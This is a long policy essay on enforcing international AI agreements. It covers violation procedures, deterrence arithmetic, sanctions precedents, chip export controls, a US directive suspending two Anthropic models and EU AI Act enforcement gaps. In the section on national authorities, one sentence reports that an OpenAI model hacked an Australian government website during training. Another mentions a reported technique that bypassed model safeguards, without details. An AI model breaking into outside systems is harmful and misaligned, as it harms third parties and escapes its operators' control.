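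The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a hawkish American think tank, raises a different objection. It argues that treating AI as a class of weapons to be counted and capped is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the real contest is over chips, factories and talent. Like Su and Jia's criticism of the nuclear analogy, this objection is weaker against limits on the largest training runs than against attempts to verify every use of AI. NIPP also maintains that China is behind and would gain most from slowing everyone down. If American officials believe that, better sensors will not persuade them to accept limits. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, concedes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

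Governments that may want an agreement later have to start preparing before they are sure they want one. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, concludes that the problems in AI could become about as manageable as those that nuclear inspectors overcame, but only if governments first develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets and set up an incomplete system they can expand quickly. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. That dialogue is still at an early stage. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed a system for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain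 accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that it was not yet operating.

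## Responding to violations

The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that a government may cheat even when it expects inspectors to catch it, unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought negotiators were paying too much attention to detection. Much of the writing on AI has the same emphasis. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, treat the institution that penalises violations as a separate component of an agreement and study only the technical means of verifying and enforcing the agreement.

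### The steps from suspicion to penalty

The treaty in the earlier example requires companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Suppose inspectors find records suggesting that a company has completed such a run without reporting it. The response could have seven steps.

| Step | What happens | Who usually decides | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Someone asks the government to explain the records | The secretariat or any member | The accused government, by stalling |
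| Formal finding | The organisation rules that a breach took place | A council of members | The accused government's allies, if the treaty requires consensus or a large majority |
| Time to correct | The government gets a deadline to file the report and deal with the company | The same council | The same allies |
| Publicity | The organisation publishes its finding | The council, or the secretariat if the treaty allows it | Council members, if they control publication |
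| Loss of benefits | The state loses its vote, technical help or access to chips | The full membership, or the states that supply the benefit | A large enough minority, or a supplier that keeps selling |
| Sanctions | Other states restrict trade, finance or travel | The UN Security Council, or states acting alone | Any permanent member of the Council |
| Coercion | States threaten or use force | The Security Council, or states claiming self-defence | Any permanent member, though a state acting alone may ignore the veto |

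The Security Council needs nine of its 15 votes to impose sanctions, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto them. The Council therefore could not punish the United States or China, the two governments whose compliance matters most.

The early steps let an innocent government explain itself and a badly organised one catch up, but they also give a cheat time to keep breaking the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a member ten days to answer another member's request for clarification. If an AI treaty allowed the same ten days, then 60 for a finding and 90 for correction, a data centre with 100,000 chips could finish five runs of 10^26 operations before anyone imposed a penalty. A treaty could reduce this risk by making the developer pause similar runs as soon as the secretariat asks for an explanation. The pause would be expensive for a company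 that had done nothing wrong, so the organisation might have to pay compensation for false alarms.

Other governments also have to believe the finding. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes how the Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration later failed to convince critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was making weapons. Roberts adds that some governments probably found it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to act on it. Evidence about AI may consist of computer logs that only specialists can interpret, which would make it easier for governments to dispute the evidence as an excuse for not acting.

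### The deterrence condition

A penalty deters a violation when

p × q × S > G,

where p is the chance that inspectors detect the breach, q is the chance that a detected breach leads to punishment, S is what the punishment costs the violator, and G is what the violator gains. The left-hand side is the expected penalty.

Suppose a state values a secret training run at 20 and would lose 100 if other states punished it. Inspectors would have a 70% chance of detecting the run, but governments punish only 20% of detected breaches. The first row of the table shows that the state would expect to gain more than it lost by cheating.

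| p | q | S | Expected penalty | Compared with a gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 100 | 14 | Too low |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 100 | 35 | Enough |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | Breaks even |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 200 | 14 | Too low |

If the chance of detecting a violation (p) is 0.7, the chance of punishing a detected violation (q) must be above about 0.29 to deter the state from cheating, so raising q to 0.5 is enough. Leaving q unchanged and making detection perfect would only make the state indifferent between cheating and complying. A mechanism that started from these figures would therefore gain more from making punishment more likely than from buying better sensors.

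Harsher penalties may not help either. Governments are more reluctant to impose them, because they hurt the punishing country's own exporters and can provoke retaliation. In the last row, doubling the penalty halves the chance that anyone will impose it, so the expected penalty stays at 14.

The condition assumes that a violator keeps its gain after being punished. In a 1961 article summarised by Roberts, Iklé used the term "restorative measures" for responses that only take the gain away, such as rebuilding the weapons that a treaty had removed. He described the cheat's view of them as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Under these measures, the state in the example would have a 14% chance of ending up where it started and an 86% chance of keeping its 20 points, for an expected gain of 17.2 points. Restorative measures alone can never make the expected gain negative, so deterrence requires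 punishment that leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied.

Iklé expected governments to be bad at this kind of punishment. The injured state may not want to endanger policies that seem more important than a past breach, and the public soon forgets. Roberts adds that a violation of a treaty with many members often threatens only a few of them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear cheating, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. A secret training run might worry the violator's main rival and hardly anyone else.

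### Punishment in other fields

Nobody can measure q for an AI treaty that does not exist, but older regimes give some idea of what makes it high or low.

| Instrument | Who must agree before the violator pays | What the violator loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council sanctions | Nine members, with no veto | Trade, finance and fuel | A permanent member can protect an ally |
| Suspension from the OPCW | Two thirds of the members voting | Votes and offices in the organisation | The loss is small |
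| Financial Action Task Force grey list | The Task Force's members, by consensus | The confidence of banks and investors | Large economies rarely have much to fear |
| US aviation ratings | The US government | New routes to the United States | Countries without such routes lose little |
| WTO retaliation | Almost nobody, once a ruling is final | Exports worth about as much as the harm done | The loser can stop a ruling from becoming final |

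North Korea's case shows that enforcement through the Security Council can be slow and fragile. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Council in 1993 and again in 2003, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until the country tested a nuclear device in 2006. The Council tightened the sanctions considerably in 2016 and 2017, with Russia and China voting in favour, but North Korea continued to build weapons. In March 2024 the UN panel that monitored the sanctions reported that the country "continued to flout" them, according to TRT World's *US, S Korea slam Russia for using veto*.

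Later that month Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen of the 15 Council members voted to keep it and China abstained (Lederer 2024, Associated Press). Western governments accused Russia of trying to hide its own purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine. The sanctions stayed in force, but the United States had to look for another way to monitor them (Davenport 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*).

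One veto could end the panel because its mandate needed renewing every year, whereas the sanctions had no expiry date. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on the same difference. After a complaint, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's allies could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Making a penalty automatic can therefore prevent a veto from blocking it, but governments must still be willing to apply it.

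The OPCW's members can vote on penalties without the Security Council, and did so against Syria. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals but later used chemical weapons again. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that had blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. OPCW members responded in 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let their own secretariat identify those responsible.

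The OPCW secretariat's new team found in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights by 87 votes to 15. The OPCW could reach a formal finding against an ally of Russia because it did not need consensus. But the suspension came four years after the attacks, and losing a vote in The Hague was a very small penalty for a government fighting a civil war.

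The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has more influence over governments that need foreign capital. Its standards are not legally binding. Officials from other countries evaluate each member, and the FATF can put a country with serious failings on its "grey list" with an action plan and deadlines. Most of the penalty comes from banks and investors, who charge the country more or move their money elsewhere. The FATF itself imposes no fines. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country was listed, though some earlier studies found little effect.

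Pakistan spent more than four years on the FATF's grey list and completed 34 required actions before it left in 2022. Evaluators can check more easily that a country has passed a law than that it is catching more criminals, so leaving the list is only moderate evidence of effectiveness. The FATF is also less useful against powerful states. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put the country on either of its lists, despite Ukraine's requests.

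Aviation uses a similar division of labour. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but it cannot ground a plane. The US aviation regulator rates foreign governments against ICAO's standards, and if a country fails, its airlines cannot add routes to the United States. In 2015 ICAO published a serious safety warning about Thailand, several countries restricted Thai airlines, and the United States lowered Thailand's rating. Thailand set up a new regulator and rechecked its airlines. ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017, but the United States restored the rating only in 2025. Mexico lost its rating in 2021 and changed its aviation law before regaining it in 2023.

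These cases are encouraging, although both countries depend heavily on tourism, which gave them an unusually strong reason to comply. Punishment was likely because each government with a valuable market could act on the audit by itself, without an international vote.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) also relies on its members' markets. If a government loses a case and does not comply, the winner can impose tariffs on the loser's exports. In 2003 the United States dropped tariffs on steel after losing a case, while the European Union was preparing to put tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods. Antigua won a case against the United States over online gambling, and in 2007 the WTO allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States did not change its law. Retaliation works badly for countries too small to do much damage. It is restorative in Iklé's sense, because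 it must not exceed the continuing harm.

Since December 2019, a government that loses a WTO case has often been able to avoid retaliation by appealing. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's Appellate Body until the body could no longer hear cases. An appeal to it now leaves the dispute unresolved, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Some members have agreed to use an alternative appeal system among themselves. It has 62 members covering 60.4% of world trade, The Brussels Times reports, but the United States has not joined. An AI treaty could have the same weakness if one government could block the appointment of judges to its tribunal.

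### Switching off a model

A government can act quickly against a developer on its own territory. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to block two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it withdrew both models from all customers.

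The government was worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites news reports that a US company had warned officials about a technique that unlocked the models' full ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the danger was serious. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

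Two weeks later the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

The directive shows that a single government department can make a company withdraw a product used, by Anthropic's account, by hundreds of millions of people. By comparison, OPCW members needed four years to take away Syria's vote. But the government, also by Anthropic's account, removed access without first making a formal finding or giving the company time to fix the problem. The directive did not enforce a treaty, and Anthropic had not broken any published rule.

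The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown says the Commerce Department had not previously treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

The letter could take the models offline only because Anthropic had not published their weights.

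### Chips as leverage

Control over chips can also affect developers in other countries. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, though not consistently. In January 2026 it made some sales easier by reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

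Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. Before the United States acted against this, the think tank IFP expected overseas rentals to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

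A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals by requiring a US licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or about 20 other places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has bought the chips. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

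The threshold is about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations and about a year for 10^25. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not train a frontier model with the chips they rent. It exempts computing for recommendation systems. Chinese companies can also still rent from data centres in the United States, where the US government can more easily cut them off.

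Enforcement will be difficult because exporters have to find out who their customers' customers are, and smuggling can become more profitable as legal routes close. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months. The Commerce Department says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) points out that the department may also face a court challenge, because it had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing power.

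Three of the eight proposed AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include export controls on AI chips. But existing controls would be a poor penalty for breaking an agreement, because China is already subject to them, and a penalty deters only if a state can avoid it by complying. Suppose losing all access to American chips would harm China by 100 points, and current controls already harm it by 80. The United States could then add only 20 points of punishment, and with p at 0.7 and q at 0.5 the expected penalty would be 7 points. To use the other 80 as leverage, Washington would have to relax the controls in return for compliance and threaten to restore them. Many American officials would resist that exchange, because they want the controls to slow China down whatever it agrees to.

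Using this leverage also gradually weakens it. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9% after the November announcement because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips. If China becomes self-sufficient, S will fall towards zero.

China also has leverage. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, and its controls on mineral exports helped make the United States back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). On 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium and two other minerals to the United States, but only until 27 January. It has threatened countermeasures if the United States goes ahead with the new chip rule.

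Each government can therefore hurt the other without an international organisation's approval, much as each player can in the repeated game described earlier. But neither has tied its threat to an AI agreement. If China withheld gallium during a trade dispute, American officials could not tell whether complying with an AI treaty would restore the supply.

### When one state is the enforcer

Foreign governments had little say over the June directive. According to DW, the United States refused Britain's request for an exemption, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access to American models. Some European politicians described the US government's power to cut off access as a "kill switch". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the decision a significant step towards normalising such cut-offs, and proposed that Europe reduce its dependence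 on foreign services.

In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees with the "kill switch" interpretation. He thinks the directive may have been a reasonable or a disproportionate response to a security problem, but was not a deliberate move against Europe. That is plausible, since American customers lost access too. But a future directive could still cut off a foreign hospital or bank that depends on the models, whatever the motive.

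Enforcement by one state can be fast, and the violator's allies cannot block it in a vote. The aviation ratings show that other governments may accept it, at least grudgingly. But the US aviation regulator applies standards that ICAO's members wrote together, and a country that fails can find out what it has to fix. By contrast, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the June order or its reasons. Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because of an earlier dispute with the Department of War, and without published reasons it could not easily disprove this.

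Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it uses a transparent process set out in law. The government has since made its dealings with developers more regular but no more public. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August but declined to publish it.

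A single enforcer will rarely punish itself. If an American company broke an AI treaty with its government's approval, the US government would not cut off that company's chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could restrict equipment, chips, memory or materials, but they depend on the United States for their security.

Governments could separate the finding of a breach from the penalty, as in aviation. An international panel would decide whether a breach had occurred, and the states that supply chips, equipment and minerals would promise in advance to restrict sales to any violator. This would raise q, because governments would not have to negotiate a response after each breach. China might still see a panel backed mainly by American allies as a form of American enforcement, so it would probably need a say in choosing the panel and a role as one of the suppliers.

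Hardware could make the penalty more automatic. Three of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would use chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep working. An authority could punish a violator by not renewing its licences, but whoever controlled the licences could also switch off a rival's data centres. If every renewal needed approval from both the American and Chinese governments, either could shut down the other's chips, but if withholding a renewal needed approval from both, either could again veto the penalty.

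### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think rival governments would stop a dangerous AI project themselves, whether or not a treaty existed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their concern is superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

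AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals have a reason to sabotage any state's project to build superintelligence. If the state keeps control of the superintelligence, it could overpower them, and if it loses control, every state is in danger. Each state knows that its rivals have this reason, so it may decide not to start. The threatened sabotage ranges from spying and cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres.

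Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant for the case in the repeated game where cheating brings a permanent lead and ordinary penalties come too late. Sabotaging the cheater's AI project would prevent that lead and would not require a vote.

The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is weaker than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first, based on intelligence about what a data centre is computing and a judgement about how close the project is to success. Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* lists critics at RAND, MIRI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy who question whether rivals could observe enough, where the red line would be, and how governments would prevent escalation.

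A numerical example shows why observation matters. Suppose one of a country's 100 largest data centres is running a prohibited project. A rival's intelligence service has a 90% chance of identifying it, and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average it will suspect 0.9 data centres correctly and almost five wrongly, so about 85% of its suspicions will be wrong. A government that attacked on this evidence would usually hit the wrong target and might start a war, but if it waited for better evidence, it might act too late.

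The threat also has to be credible. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and each would hesitate to bomb the other's data centres. Covert sabotage is more plausible but may only delay a project, and a developer can prepare for it by keeping copies of its model elsewhere. International law prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission, and training a model probably would not count as the armed attack that self-defence requires.

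Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that governments will consider sabotage anyway, so they should make the threat more stable, for instance by agreeing in advance what would provoke it. The argument is reasonable if governments expect superintelligence to be decisive. If they doubt it, or think they can catch up, they may not risk sabotage, and a rival that guesses this will not be deterred.

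Attacks on nuclear sites are the nearest precedent, and their results are mixed. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iraq then put more effort into the secret enrichment programme that inspectors later missed. Historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq more determined to build one. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer account for the country's highly enriched uranium.

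An attack can therefore reduce the chance of detecting the next violation. The threat of an attack could increase that chance if inspections let a government reliably show that its data centres were not worth attacking. But a government that expected an attack anyway would have good reason to hide its data centres and withhold their locations from inspectors.

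## Enabling national authorities to apply the rules

A government has few good ways to stop a company in another country, so most of the work of applying an AI treaty falls to officials in the country where the company operates. If that country ratifies a duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations but passes no law requiring developers to do so, a developer there can legally leave its runs unreported, and nobody can fine it.

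To apply the rules, a country needs a law that sets out who must report, to whom, and the penalty for failing to report. It needs a regulator with the power to demand records and enter data centres, engineers who can tell whether someone has altered the records, and computers for testing models. It also needs courts, because a judge may have to authorise a search and a company must be able to challenge a fine. Otherwise, officials could use the reporting law to punish a firm they dislike.

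Finally, people need somewhere to report incidents. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A government can do little about a break-in like this until someone reports it. In October three US agencies published ten practices for handling such incidents, including how to report them, but the practices are voluntary, according to Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

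Few governments have all of this for AI. The European Union has a detailed law but too few regulators to apply it, while Britain has a well-staffed testing institute that cannot compel companies to do anything.

### The EU's missing authorities

The EU's AI Act applies directly to companies in all 27 member states, but national authorities must enforce most of it. Each state must name at least one notifying authority, which approves the independent firms that check certain AI products before sale, and a market surveillance authority, which investigates products already in use (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can see a company's documentation, data sets and source code, order it to correct a problem and impose penalties. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose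 models.

States had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. By June 2026, nine had named both kinds of authority, twelve had got part of the way and six had named none, by the count of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that tracks the law. In November the Commission confirmed that six governments still had no authority and that ten others had taken only provisional decisions, according to the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026). The six were Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia. (The June count had treated Hungary as finished, on the strength of a 2025 government decree.)

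Lack of money explains little of the delay. Lithuania had named both authorities by June, while Estonia, another small Baltic state, had named neither. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* quotes the responsible minister, Liisa Pakosta, as saying the decisions could come early in the next parliament. Pakosta partly blamed the EU for rewriting its AI rules in the meantime, and would prefer a single EU authority to 27 national ones. Estonia seems to lack incentive more than capacity. The Commission can take a late government to court, and in November a German member of the European Parliament, Sergey Lagodinsky, asked it to begin proceedings.

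EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reports that a ban on AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. But Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that enforcement of the Act's bans can begin in practice only once a state has set up its authority. Because of the delay, somebody in Austria who finds such an app may have no Austrian regulator to complain to under the Act. The AI Office can act where the app's maker also built the underlying model, or where the system is part of one of the largest online platforms, so the gap mainly affects enforcement against smaller companies.

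The lack of national authorities also holds up the firms that check products. Hanane Taidi, who heads their trade association, told Euronews (2025) that these firms cannot get official approval until the national structures exist.

In July 2026 the EU responded by postponing the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its preamble that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The obligations for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, were due in August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys start on 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that states have until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under supervision.

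Some delay was hard to avoid because the first official standard for high-risk systems did not appear until October 2026. But the Act does not apply to most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their makers change them significantly. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, says a hiring system sold before the new date might stay outside the law indefinitely. Companies therefore have a reason to sell their riskiest systems early, and the delay could permanently exempt some systems. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension if more standards are late.

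The AI Office has moved faster than most governments. It gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal demands for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

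Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff when the powers began. Under the July law, the Commission should give the AI Office adequate staff and money, but the amount is left to the normal budget process. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes criticism of both the pace and the resources of enforcement. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reports that some experts would go further and create a European digital agency. A central agency would spare small countries from competing for the same few engineers, though governments would have to give up powers that many of them have not yet started to use.

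### Testers without powers

Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before their release. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, calls it the best-funded agency of its kind, with £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and gives ministers information they could not easily get elsewhere. For example, it found that recent open models, which anyone can download, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government that restricts a closed model because of its hacking ability can therefore expect the restriction to help for only a few months.

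The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department and has no legal power of its own to make a company hand over a model. It depends on developers' goodwill, and a company that disliked its findings could offer less access next time. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. A legal right of access would protect it from being shut out, but company engineers might then speak to it less freely and leave the answers to lawyers. Aviation deals with a similar problem by separating the investigators who explain a crash from the regulators who punish airlines. Britain could likewise keep the institute as a tester and give a different body the power to demand access and impose fines.

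The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year, according to the same column. At the $500,000 per specialist assumed earlier for an international inspectorate, that would pay for 20 people and leave nothing for computing. The center also relies on voluntary agreements with developers, even though it belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the June directive. A larger testing centre might have given the department a written technical finding to act on and Anthropic something specific to fix or dispute.

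### How the ozone treaty paid for compliance

Under the Montreal Protocol, members paid poorer countries to build the national capacity that the treaty required. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to stop using the main ozone-destroying chemicals, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and insulating foam. China and India still stayed out, objecting that they would have to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, and both countries joined within two years.

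The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemical. If a refrigerator factory has to replace its equipment to use a different coolant, the fund covers the conversion but not the factory's ordinary running costs. Industrialised countries contribute according to the UN's scale of payments, and since 1991 the fund has approved more than $4 billion of spending. Seven developing and seven industrialised countries run it, and a decision needs a majority in each group.

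The fund also helps pay for national ozone offices in more than 140 countries. These offices collect data, license imports and train customs officers. For larger projects, the fund pays in instalments. Before the next payment, an outside check establishes whether the country has met its latest target, and the fund can reduce the payment if it has not.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a ten-member Implementation Committee reviews countries that fall behind on phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. Another member, the secretariat or the country itself can raise the case. The committee usually asks for a plan with dates, and the full membership can then offer help, issue a warning or suspend the country's rights under the treaty. In 1995 Russia said it would miss the coming deadline. The other members allowed it to export the chemicals only to other former Soviet states, while foreign donors paid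 to close its factories. Production ended in December 2000, almost five years late.

Trade rules gave countries another reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993, so a country that stayed out would gradually lose its suppliers and customers. Every UN member state has since ratified the protocol. The effects of the money and the trade rules are hard to separate because both began at about the same time. The fund made compliance affordable, but it would have given a country little reason to stop selling CFCs to outsiders at a profit.

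### The return of CFC-11

By 2010 the Montreal Protocol had banned nearly all production of CFC-11, a chemical once used to make foam. Old foam and refrigerators still leak it, so scientists expected emissions to fall slowly. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012. The most likely explanation was unreported new production.

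The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that summer that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to estimate that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. Nobody has located all of the rest, partly because much of the world is too far from a monitoring station.

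China inspected foam makers across the country, closed illegal production sites and tightened its controls on raw materials. Montzka and colleagues later calculated that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008–2012. A study led by Sunyoung Park found that annual emissions from eastern China fell by about 10,000 tonnes from their 2014–2017 levels, and that production had probably begun to drop before the first paper came out. Chinese enforcement may therefore not explain the whole decline.

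China had received large sums from the fund and had a working environmental authority, but the illegal production still went on for about five years. Its national capacity did allow a quick response once outsiders had found the violation. The members never formally declared China in breach or penalised it. Publicity and the Chinese government's own interest in stopping illegal producers seem to have been enough.

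An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's fund and national ozone offices more easily than the atmospheric monitoring. CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for decades, so a laboratory on a Korean island could detect production that Chinese officials had missed. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so foreign inspectors would depend much more on what the national regulator was able and willing to find.

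### The health regulations' missed deadline

The International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, required far more of national authorities and came with far less help. The 196 countries bound by them must be able to detect an outbreak anywhere on their territory, notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging it a possible international emergency, and respond. Countries had until June 2012 to build these "core capacities", which include laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff.

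Only about a fifth of countries said they had met the deadline. By late 2014, 64 countries said they had the required capacities and 81 had asked for another two years. By then, Ebola had already spread in Guinea for about three months before anyone identified it, and had reached Liberia and Sierra Leone. More than 11,000 people died. The regulations told countries to help one another find the money "to the extent possible" but set up no fund, and a country that missed the deadline could simply ask for an extension.

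| | Montreal Protocol | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| What a state had to build | Controls on a short list of chemicals | Laboratories, surveillance and trained staff across the health system |
| Who paid | A dedicated fund with set contributions | Mostly the state itself, with scattered aid |
| Who checked | The secretariat, a committee and outside auditors | The state itself, with voluntary outside reviews from 2016 |
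| What happened after a missed target | A plan with dates, and possible loss of funding or trade | An extension |

Funding explains only part of the difference. A few dozen factories made nearly all the world's CFCs, whereas an outbreak can start in any village, so the health regulations would have been harder to carry out even with a generous fund. Official measures of capacity can also mislead. In 2019 an index of 195 countries ranked the United States the best prepared for an epidemic, but it then had one of the highest death tolls from COVID-19. Amendments to the regulations that took effect in September 2025 create a mechanism to coordinate funding and require each state to name a national authority for the regulations, though the United States has rejected them.

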